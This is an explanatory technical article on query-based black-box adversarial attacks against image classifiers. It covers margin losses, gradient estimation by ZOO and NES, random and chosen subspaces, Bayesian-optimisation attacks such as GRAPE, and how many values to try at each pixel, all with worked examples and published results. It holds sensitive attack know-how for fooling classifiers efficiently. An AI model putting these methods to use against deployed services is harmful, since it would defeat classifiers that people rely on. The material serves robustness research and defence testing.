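# Search-space design and query efficiency in black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

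## What is a query-based black-box attack, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns the class it rates most likely, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong class. A query-based black-box attack searches for such an image without looking inside the classifier. The attacker submits an image, uses the answer to decide how to change it, and submits it again, until the classifier returns a wrong class or the permitted tries run out. Each submission and its answer make up one query.

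The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and an attack's search space is the set of perturbations it can try. One attack may allow any value at any pixel, another only squares of a single colour, and a third only changes to a few pixels. The choice of search space has a large effect on how many queries the attack needs.

### The definition

For a computer, an image is a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. Each number is the value of one coordinate, which is one colour channel of one pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so each has 3,072 coordinates. Images from the much larger ImageNet collection, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, have 150,528.

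Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. The classifier gives each class k a score f_k and picks the class with the highest. If x is the original image with d coordinates, y its true class and ε (epsilon) the largest change allowed, then an altered image x̂ is adversarial when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^d.$$

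The first condition is that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The second is that the change is small, as measured by the ℓp norm. The third is that the result is a valid image, so a coordinate already at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, even if epsilon is larger.

To search efficiently, an attacker wants to know how near the classifier is to erring. The usual gauge is the margin loss, the true class's score minus the highest other score:

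$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

The loss is positive while the true class leads and negative once another class has overtaken it. Its exact definition varies between papers. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, cuts the loss off at zero, so that zero means success. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, whichever classes those are. This difference is never negative, so an attacker who uses it also has to check the label.

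### One attack, query by query

Suppose an invented classifier labels images as cat, dog or fox. Its input is a greyscale image of four pixels with the values 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.30. The true class is "cat", and the attack may change each pixel by at most 0.10.

| Query | Proposed change | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | starting value |
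| 2 | pixel 1 up to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 | keep |
| 3 | pixel 2 up to 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.21 | reject |
| 4 | pixel 2 down to 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.03 | keep |
| 5 | pixel 3 up to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.06 | keep and stop |

The third query counted the same as the others but brought the attack no closer to success. An attack needs more queries when its search space contains many such proposals.

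As a formula, with x_t for the current image, u_t for the proposed direction and μ for the size of the step, the rule is

$$h_t = L(x_t + \mu u_t) - L(x_t), \qquad \text{accept the step only if } h_t < 0.$$

The attacker then clips the result to the allowed range. The loss of the current image is already stored, so each comparison needs only one new query. Square Attack runs the same loop but changes whole squares of pixels instead of single pixels.

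Other attacks use their queries to estimate the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each coordinate. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest method in its account of an attack called ZOO. Each coordinate in turn is nudged up and then down, and the two losses are compared. This takes two queries per coordinate, or 301,056 for one complete gradient of a 224×224-pixel colour image, so ZOO works on randomly chosen coordinates instead. Because a single new proposal may take several queries to produce, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out, counting iterations is no substitute for counting queries.

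### Goals and limits

The toy attack was untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular class t, and the loss becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. With "fox" as the target, the five queries above reduced this loss from 0.50 to 0.32, which was not enough to succeed. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but when there are many classes, an untargeted success seldom lands on the class a targeted attacker wants.

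Three measures of perturbation size are common, illustrated here with the toy perturbation (+0.10, −0.10, +0.10, 0). The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any coordinate, here 0.10. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, here √0.03 or about 0.17. The l0 norm is the number of changed coordinates, here 3. In a colour image, where each pixel has three coordinates, counting changed pixels instead can give a number as low as a third of the l0 norm.

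The l-infinity and l2 limits allow very different perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues attack ImageNet classifiers under an l-infinity limit of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and separately under an l2 limit of 5. On a 224-by-224 color image, a perturbation that changes every coordinate by plus or minus 0.05 (a vertex of the region the l-infinity limit allows) has an l2 length of about 19.4, far above the l2 limit. The l2 limit allows every coordinate to change by about 0.013. It also allows 25 coordinates to change from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same, which the l-infinity limit forbids.

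None of the three is a good model of a real adversary, who seldom has any reason to stay within 0.05. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the limits on the narrower ground that a classifier that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. A classifier that withstands the small changes may still fail under realistic ones.

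### What the attacker sees

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as the full statement of an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main families of attack differ in what the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the exact gradient. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the class scores or probabilities, which are enough to compute the margin loss. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, the attacker receives only the top class. For a targeted label-only attack, *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes that the attacker has no access to scores, gradients, parameters or training data, but has a fixed number of queries and at least one reference image that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

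A label-only attacker on the toy image would have seen "cat" four times and then "dog", and couldn't have known that the second query was useful and the third wasn't. In label-only attacks, the attacker therefore usually starts with an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong, as Zheng and colleagues describe.

A transfer attack needs no exploratory queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and submits it hoping that the target makes the same mistake.

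Actual services often fall between these types. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) add the case where a service returns scores for only its top few classes. They consider this the most likely setting for deployed classifiers, but found only one earlier attack designed for it. They also list hybrid attacks, which use both a surrogate and queries. They criticize the field for comparing new attacks with older ones that had less information to work with, which makes the new attacks look better.

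White-box attacks came first. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to make adversarial examples. Bhambri and colleagues' chronology of black-box attacks starts in February 2016, when Papernot and colleagues trained a local substitute for the target. Gradient-free search followed in December 2016, and ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores, in November 2017. The Boundary Attack of February 2018 used only labels. In July 2018, Ilyas and colleagues focused on attacks with limited queries and information. Ten of the chronology's nineteen entries date from the first eight months of 2019, including a combinatorial search by Moon and colleagues and SimBA, a simple attack that works coordinate by coordinate. Square Attack built on this work. The 2025 version of BlackboxBench implemented 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks, and new attacks such as GuidedRay were still appearing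 in 2026.

### The measures

The query budget is the maximum number of queries allowed per image. The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within that budget. Experimenters normally attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, since the others need no attack.

Suppose an attack with a budget of 1,000 queries per image succeeds on eight images out of ten, after 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 40, 150 and 900 queries. The success rate is 80%. Over the successes, the average is about 147 queries and the median is 25. The image that took 900 queries accounts for most of the average but has little effect on the median, which is why papers commonly report both. Papers differ in how their averages treat failed images, and *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) warns that a plain average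 shifts with the success rate.

A success rate means little without its query budget, and budgets vary widely between papers. Javeri and colleagues allow 1,000 queries per image, Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 10,000 in their main comparison, and the *Parsimonious* paper allows 20,000. Suya and colleagues allow 100,000 for a targeted attack that receives only the top class's score.

### Why anyone counts queries

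NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main challenge in black-box attacks is reducing the number of queries. Suya and colleagues note that services charge for queries and limit how fast they can be sent. At one query per second, 10,000 queries take almost three hours and 100,000 take more than a day.

An attack also risks discovery because it sends many nearly identical images, which a service can look for if it records its queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the number of highly similar queries in a label-only attack at up to tens of thousands. Queries are not always scarce, however. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware, where no one counts the queries.

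How often criminals use these methods is a separate question. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used an optimisation loop.

Researchers who test defences are the more regular users of these attacks. On their own machines a query takes only computing time, so they can run a great many. In one test, Andriushchenko and colleagues restarted their attack 50 times with 20,000 queries each, up to a million queries per image. Such tests help check for gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the term for defences that, by design or by accident, make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker.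 The adversarial examples still exist but are harder to find by following gradients. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The slope is then exactly zero at almost every point, so a gradient-following attack has no direction to follow, yet a change of 0.10 still moves the scores as before. The propose-and-compare loop can still make progress because it takes steps of that size and doesn't use the slope.

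A white-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker and should do better, so Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as strong evidence of gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a clear instance in a model that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST (28 by 28 grey pixels, 784 coordinates) and was trained on adversarial examples under an l-infinity limit. Under an l2 limit of 2.5, the model still classified 36.0% of images correctly after 100 restarts of projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack, but only 2.4% after a single run of the gradient-free Square Attack with 10,000 queries.

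A failed black-box attack proves much less. Carlini and colleagues point out that randomised answers defeat many gradient-free methods. A defender can also defeat score-based attacks by coarsening the scores. The attack's own search space can cause failure too. On the same digit model, under the same limit and budget, the score-based attack SignHunter left accuracy at 94.9%. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the perturbations SignHunter considers, which change every coordinate up or down by the same small amount. Under that l2 limit, the amount is about 0.09 per pixel, and SignHunter could not change a few pixels by more.

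## Does a larger search space always need more queries?

SignHunter tries two values per coordinate. An attack that also tries the values in between has vastly more perturbations to choose from. Take a CIFAR-10 image under an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Image files store each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a coordinate can move by anything from −4 to +4, which makes nine levels (fewer for coordinates already close to 0 or 255). Over 3,072 coordinates the two search spaces contain

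$$9^{3072} \approx 10^{2931} \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{3072} \approx 10^{925}$$

perturbations. No attack could work through either list. If the classifier's answers gave no hint of progress and only one perturbation succeeded, the attacker would have to try half the list on average, and the count would decide everything. The margin loss does give hints, and with them the count matters much less.

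Suppose the loss were linear, so that each coordinate i had a fixed slope g_i and a perturbation δ changed the loss by the sum of its separate effects:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i.$$

If the loss is linear, an attacker can find every slope with 3,073 queries, one on the original image and one for each coordinate raised on its own by a single step. The attacker would then lower each coordinate with a positive slope by 4 and raise each one with a negative slope by 4. The seven inner levels would never help, because a straight line over an interval is lowest at one of its ends. Both search spaces therefore have the same best perturbation. Finding it takes the same number of queries in each, because that number depends on the number of coordinates, even though one space is about 2,007 orders of magnitude larger.

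A real classifier's loss is close to linear only over short distances, so the slopes become inaccurate as the image changes. For a 224-by-224 colour image, even one full set takes 150,529 queries, more than any of the per-image budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 that the attacks above allow, so attackers have to use rough estimates.

### Two ways to estimate a gradient

With e_i for a unit change to coordinate i alone and h for a small step, the up-and-down comparison in Chen's *ZOO* (2017) gives the slope estimate

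$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

ZOO's random choice of coordinates favours those likely to matter.

Ilyas and colleagues took another route in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, moves all the coordinates at once in random directions. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the formula, here with B for the number of directions:

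$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Each u_i is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the test step. The bracket, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope along u_i, and the attacker adds up the directions weighted by their slopes. Suppose there are two coordinates with slopes 3 and −1. The direction (1, 0.5) has slope 2.5 and contributes (2.5, 1.25), which has the wrong sign in the second coordinate. The direction (0.5, −1) also has slope 2.5 and contributes (1.25, −2.5). The average of the two contributions is (1.875, −0.625), which points exactly along the true gradient, (3, −1).

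Each step takes 2B queries, regardless of image size. The attacker then moves every coordinate by a fixed amount against the sign of its estimated slope, as *Output Randomization* (2021) describes, and clips the result to the allowed range.

A gradient estimate from so few queries is noisy. For a nearly linear loss, its expected squared error is (d+1)/B times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of coordinates and B is the number of directions sampled. With 50 directions (100 queries) and 150,528 coordinates, the error is about 55 times as long as the gradient. Such estimates are usually judged by their cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a perpendicular one. In this example, the cosine is about 0.018.

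ZOO does no better on this measure. A hundred queries give it the exact slopes of 50 coordinates, and an estimate built from 50 random coordinates also has a cosine of about 0.018 with the full gradient. NES has the advantage under an l-infinity limit because it gives the attacker a sign for all 150,528 coordinates, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while ZOO supports a useful change to only 50. If every slope were equally steep and the loss stayed linear, the NES step would lower the loss about 44 times as much as the ZOO step.

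### What the convergence rates say

In classical optimisation theory, the number of function values such methods need grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects the best-known of these results, which are due to Nesterov and Spokoiny. In the table below, L limits how fast the gradient can change between points, μ is the minimum upward curvature in any direction, and τ is the target accuracy.

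| Assumption about the loss | Goal | Function values needed, up to a constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curves upward everywhere, smooth gradient | Loss within τ of its minimum | d(L/μ) log(1/τ) |
| The same, using momentum | The same | d√(L/μ) log(1/τ) |
| Any shape, smooth gradient | A point where the gradient is no longer than τ | dL/τ² |

Yue and colleagues explain intuitively that a method that uses only function values should be about d times slower than one that uses gradients, because a gradient consists of d numbers and a function value is a single number.

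These rates are upper bounds for the worst loss that meets the assumptions, and an image classifier meets them imperfectly. Many networks consist of piecewise linear units, whose gradient jumps where the linear pieces meet. The goal also differs, because an attack stops as soon as the margin turns negative, which can happen long before the gradient approaches zero.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) acted on this kind of result in *AutoZOOM* by shrinking the search space. They cite an error that falls as √(d/T) after T steps in d dimensions, so a sixteenth of the dimensions should need a sixteenth of the steps to reach the same error. Their attack searches a small image and enlarges each proposal to full size. It cut ZOO's average query count by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it also replaced ZOO's coordinate-by-coordinate estimates with estimates along a single random direction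 per step, so the reduction can't be attributed to the smaller space alone.

### When a smaller space helps

A smaller space has fewer directions to test, but it also leaves out part of the gradient. Let the attacker search an n-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space, meaning all the combinations of n fixed patterns, and let ρ be the share of the gradient's length that lies inside it:

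$$\rho = \frac{\|\text{part of } g \text{ inside the subspace}\|_2}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The attacker now measures the slope along B random directions within the subspace, all at right angles to one another, using tiny steps. Adding up the directions weighted by their slopes recovers exactly the part of the gradient that lies along them. On average, B directions out of n capture a fraction B/n of the squared length that the subspace contains, and the subspace contains ρ² of the total. So the squared cosine averages ρ²B/n, and

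$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}.$$

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for a label-only attack, which learns only the sign of each slope. The proof assumes directions at right angles to each other and a smoothly changing gradient. In the limit of tiny steps, it introduces a factor between 2/π and 1 (close to 0.8 in a large subspace). The table omits this factor and compares the full space of a 224-by-224 colour image with subspaces that have a sixteenth as many dimensions (9,408).

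| Search space | Dimensions | ρ | Cosine with B = 100 | B needed for a cosine of 0.052 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 150,528 | 1 | 0.026 | 400 |
| Random subspace | 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 400 |
| Well-chosen subspace | 9,408 | 0.5 | 0.052 | 100 |
| Badly chosen subspace | 9,408 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 2,500 |

Discarding fifteen sixteenths of the dimensions at random does not improve the gradient estimate. The remaining subspace holds about n/d of the gradient's squared length, so ρ is about √(n/d), and the formula becomes √(n/d) × √(B/n) = √(B/d), which does not depend on n. A smaller space improves the estimate only if ρ² is greater than n/d, meaning it holds more than its proportional share of the gradient's squared length. The number of queries then falls by a factor of ρ²d/n, which is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the well-chosen subspace.

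Li and colleagues report that their subspaces of this size reached ρ = 0.5, so attackers can achieve the case in the third row. They put the resulting cosine at around 0.06, but their formula gives at most 0.052, and about 0.041 for an attacker who sees only labels.

The advantage of a well-chosen subspace is also limited. After 9,408 directions, the attacker has measured the whole subspace, and further queries cannot raise the cosine above 0.5. In the full space, reaching 0.5 takes 37,632 directions, but the estimate keeps improving after that. Few attackers would use that many queries on one gradient. However, the attack as a whole has the same limit, because a small space may contain no adversarial example within the permitted perturbation size, however many queries the attacker makes.

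### Attacks in random subspaces

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, ran an experiment that bears directly on the formula, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a wide residual network, a standard image classifier. For each image, they drew a set of random directions at right angles to one another and restricted the attack to combinations of these directions, which stayed fixed throughout. Each step compared the results of two queries to update a running estimate of the gradient, then adjusted the image accordingly. The attack was untargeted, with at most 2,000 queries per image.

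Beyond about 500 dimensions, the failure rate and the mean and median query counts barely changed. At 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on roughly 10% of images, comparable to its failure rate in the full 3,072-dimensional space.

The cosine formula predicts this flat line even if the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, because a random subspace holds only its proportional share of the gradient. The line therefore need not be evidence, as Yan and colleagues take it to be, that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image has coordinates. For most of these images, the attack found an adversarial example within 2,000 queries while restricted to 500 random directions out of 3,072, which establishes that adversarial examples are plentiful. The result is also consistent with the view that a random reduction of the search space does not reduce the number of queries. Yan and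 colleagues concluded that random directions helped only to a limited extent, and then built their subspaces from other models' gradients, which lined up with the target's gradient much better.

### Small images and large ones

If the number of queries rose in proportion to the number of coordinates, an attack on ImageNet would need far more queries than the same attack on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues' comparisons provide a test of this, using untargeted NES attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset and at most 10,000 queries per image. The median query counts include only successful attacks.

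| Classifier | Coordinates | Epsilon | Median queries | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide residual network (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1,300 | 3.5% |
| GDAS (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.031 | 800 | 0.0% |
| PyramidNet (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1,300 | 5.1% |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 0.05 | 900 | 17.9% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 268,203 | 0.05 | 800 | 19.3% |
| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 328,683 | 0.05 | 1,300 | 38.5% |

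In these results, the median number of queries does not grow in proportion to d. Inception-v3's input has 87 times as many coordinates as the wide residual network's, so scaling the latter's median of 1,300 queries by that factor would give about 113,000. The actual median is 800, and it would stay below 10,000 even with failures included, since four in five attacks succeeded within the budget. Failure rates do rise on ImageNet, however.

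Part of the explanation may lie in the l-infinity limit. On a linear loss, a step lowers the loss by its l2 length times the gradient's length times the cosine between the two. The cosine of a random estimate shrinks as √(B/d) when d grows. The l2 length of a step that changes every coordinate by epsilon grows as ε√d. Multiplied together,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;\cdot\;\|g\|_2\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{B}{d}} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\sqrt{B},$$

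and d cancels. (Keeping only the signs of the estimate costs about a fifth of this.) Larger images make the estimate worse and give the attacker more room to move, in equal measure. Under an l2 limit the step has a fixed length, nothing cancels, and extra dimensions do hurt. The argument assumes a loss that stays roughly linear and gradients of similar length in the different classifiers, neither of which Yan and colleagues measured. Their epsilon was also 1.6 times as large on ImageNet, which by itself makes those attacks easier.

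### Effective dimension

Yue and colleagues set out from the same puzzle. Theory says that cost grows with d, yet, as they note, a few hundred steps of a gradient-free method can be enough to find an adversarial image. Their answer is that the curvature of the loss matters more than the number of coordinates. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss bends in every direction. Its singular values s_1, s_2, …, in falling order, give the strength of the bending, and Yue and colleagues define the effective dimension as

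$$\mathrm{ED}_\alpha = \sup_x \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i(x)^\alpha,$$

the largest value that the sum takes anywhere. The exponent α depends on the algorithm and is 1 for the basic random-direction method.

Why bending should matter becomes clear on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss. A step based on one random direction makes the same average headway as a gradient step of the same rate, but it also sends the image sideways in all the other directions. In a flat direction the sideways movement does no harm. In a curved one it pushes the loss back up, and the attacker has to take shorter steps to compensate. Working out the best step size shows that the random method needs about

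$$2 + \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_d}{s_1}$$

times as many steps as a method that knows the gradient. If the loss bends equally in all directions, this is d + 2, the classical penalty. If most directions are nearly flat, it is far less. For 150,528 coordinates and a largest singular value of 1, the sum comes to:

| How the singular values fall | Their sum (ED₁) |
| --- | --- |
| All equal to 1 | 150,528 |
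| 1/√i | 775 |
| 1/i | 12.5 |
| 1/i² | 1.6 |

For quadratic losses, Yue and colleagues prove that ED₁ can replace dL in the classical rate. For general non-convex losses, they need a new algorithm and an additional smoothness assumption. The rate then still includes a term proportional to d, though this term matters less as the target accuracy increases.

This explanation is plausible for adversarial attacks but unproven. The two fast-falling curves that Yue and colleagues show come from a least-squares model and a three-layer network on MNIST, and they describe how the loss bends as the model's weights change. An attacker changes pixels, so whether the loss is equally flat in most pixel directions has to be measured separately.

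A gradient concentrated in a few coordinates would help in another way. Qiu and Tong (2024), in *Gradient Compressed Sensing*, assume that at every point some s coordinates hold a fixed share of the gradient's squared length. Those s coordinates form a small subspace with a high ρ, but the attacker doesn't know which ones they are. Finding them takes few queries. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2 along the fifth of eight coordinates and zero along the others. Raising all eight by 0.001 changes the loss by 0.002. Raising the first by 0.001, the second by 0.002 and so on changes it by 0.010. The ratio of the two changes is 5, which identifies the coordinate after three queries, including one on the unaltered image. The same method would work with eight thousand coordinates.

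In practice the other slopes distort the ratio, so Qiu and Tong divide the coordinates into random groups and narrow each group down in stages. The number of queries per step grows as s log log(d/s), which barely depends on d. However, their guarantee requires the steep coordinate in each group to outweigh all the others combined by a factor of about 135. In tests on functions of 10,000 dimensions, the method beat twelve other methods.

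### One space, several search methods

Bayesian optimisation keeps the information from earlier queries, most of which the attacks above discard. The attacker fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the answers so far. The model predicts the loss at untried perturbations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the attacker uses both to choose the next query. The method has a poor reputation in high dimensions, because an attacker can learn very little about a thousand-dimensional region from a few hundred queries.

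*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) avoids the problem by modelling only the neighbourhood of the current image. The attack alternates between two stages. It first makes five queries, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the local gradient as much as possible. It then takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction with the largest expected decrease in loss, given that the loss decreases. An earlier method, MPD, chose the direction most likely to lower the loss. Suwandi and Yin illustrate the difference with two directions whose estimated slopes are −2 ± 1 and −0.2 ± 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, but their expected decreases are 2.05 and 0.21.

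They compared nine methods on MNIST (784 dimensions, epsilon 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (1,024 dimensions, one per pixel instead of one per colour channel, epsilon 0.2). The attacker saw the class scores, and the counts are averages over ten runs. Six of the nine were:

| Method | Queries, MNIST | Queries, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation over the whole region | 1,589 | 2,563 |
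| TuRBO, which models several small regions | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| MPD | 827 | 1,338 |
| NEST-BO, which also models curvature | 719 | 1,123 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

All the methods searched the same space on each dataset, yet the number of queries still varied ninefold. GRAPE also used fewer than the 785 and 1,025 queries that would reveal every slope of a linear loss. This is possible because an attack needs only enough of the gradient to change the label. When Suwandi and Yin replaced GRAPE's five chosen queries with random ones, its query count on MNIST rose from 216 to 371, still less than half of MPD's 827. Most of the gain over MPD therefore comes from the rule for choosing directions.

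The size of GRAPE's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Suwandi and Yin state that MNIST attacks stop at 2,000 queries and that a failure counts as 2,000. Ten runs averaging 1,971 therefore cannot have a standard deviation above about 250, yet they report 498 for random search. The other eight methods are random search and seven forms of Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison doesn't show how GRAPE would perform against NES or Square Attack. Both perturbation limits are also generous. An epsilon of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps out of 255, compared with the four at the start of this section. The computing time for fitting the model grows with the cube of the number of stored answers, which matters little after 300 queries but would matter a great deal after 10,000. The larger of the two test spaces has less than 1% of the dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour image.

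## How many values should be tried at each pixel?

An attack's candidate set is the set of values it may try at one pixel or coordinate. GRAPE picks each change from a continuous range, but most score-based attacks under an l-infinity limit choose from far fewer values, and many allow only +epsilon and −epsilon at each coordinate. SignHunter and Square Attack both use this two-value set. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes Square Attack as setting the pixels in each square to plus or minus epsilon.

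### The case for two values

When the loss is linear, the inner values never help, as the nine-level example above showed, and the best perturbation is a vertex:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\delta_i \;=\; -\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|, \qquad \text{reached at } \delta_i=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

Moon, An and Song make the same point in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, using the linear programming theorem that a linear function over a bounded region with flat sides reaches its best value at a corner. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack, moves to that corner in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step and moves toward a new corner each time.

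The conclusion also holds for some nonlinear losses. Suppose the loss is linear or curves downward in each coordinate when the others are fixed. Moving a coordinate to the better end of its range then never raises the loss, because an inner value can be better than both ends only if the loss curves upward somewhere between them. An attacker who does this for every coordinate in turn reaches a vertex at least as good as the starting point, however strongly the coordinates interact.

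The evidence on how often real losses bend upward enough to matter is usually indirect. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained network, with an epsilon of 8 brightness steps out of 255. Most of the resulting changes were −8 or +8, and they report a similar result on ImageNet. But the usual l-infinity version of PGD moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its slope, then clips. A coordinate whose slope keeps its sign ends up at the limit however shallow the slope is, so these results partly reflect how PGD works.

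*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counted the values in 1,000 successful adversarial examples generated at an epsilon of 4/255 by AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. The last column gives the shares that an even spread over the nine levels would produce.

| Size of change (steps of 1/255) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Even spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 70.43% | 42.23% | 22.2% |
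| 3 | 8.40% | 18.47% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 6.46% | 13.59% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 6.14% | 12.51% | 22.2% |
| 0 | 8.57% | 13.20% | 11.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that successful perturbations overwhelmingly take the extreme values, which is fair for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the extremes are the most common size of change, but 58% of the values lie inside the limit. It is also unclear from the counts whether those inner values contributed anything. A coordinate with almost no slope can take any value, and the same examples might have succeeded with every value moved to the nearest extreme.

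In a more direct test, Moon and colleagues searched only the vertices, using 100 images and the same adversarially trained network. A greedy search reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, which can use any value within the limit. A search that could also undo its earlier choices did slightly better than PGD. At least for that network, excluding the inner values did not noticeably reduce the loss the attack reached.

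### Where two values fall short

Upward bending is easy to illustrate with a single coordinate. Let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = 0.085 - 0.06\,\delta + 0.01\,\delta^2,$$

with δ in brightness steps from −4 to +4. At +4 the loss is 0.005 and the classifier is still right. At +3 it is −0.005 and the attack has succeeded. An attack that tries only the extremes misses this example. (It doesn't follow that an attacker has to try all nine levels. The losses at −4, 0 and +4 are enough to fit the parabola and find its lowest point.)

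Clipping at the image range does less damage. A coordinate at 254 can rise by only one step, so a nominal +4 becomes +1 and the attacker is choosing between −4 and +1. The allowed region is still a box, and a linear loss is still lowest at one of its corners. However, the two candidates no longer change the coordinate by the same amount, and at 255 one of them doesn't change it at all.

Under an l2 limit the argument fails even for a linear loss. The allowed region is now a ball, which has no corners, and the best perturbation changes each coordinate in proportion to its slope. An attack that changes every coordinate by the same amount can achieve at most the fraction

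$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\;\|g\|_2}$$

of the best possible reduction, where the numerator is the sum of the absolute slopes. For two coordinates with slopes 3 and −1 this is 89%. For slopes drawn from a normal distribution it is about 80%, which is a tolerable loss. If a single one of MNIST's 784 pixels had all the slope, it would be 3.6%.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), which introduced SignHunter, reports that the attack's failure rate rose from 7% to 21% on CIFAR-10 and from 2% to 23% on ImageNet when an l2 limit replaced the l-infinity limit. The shape of the region doesn't explain the whole increase, because the l2 limits on these two datasets, spread evenly, allow each coordinate only about a fifth of the change that the l-infinity limits do.

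### What a larger candidate set costs

If an attack has m possible values for each of a pixel's three channels and tries every combination, it makes m³ queries for that pixel.

| Values per channel | Queries per pixel | Pixels covered by 20,000 queries | One pass over a CIFAR-10 image | One pass over a 224×224 image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 2,500 | 8,192 | 401,408 |
| 3 | 27 | 740 | 27,648 | 1,354,752 |
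| 9 | 729 | 27 | 746,496 | 36,578,304 |

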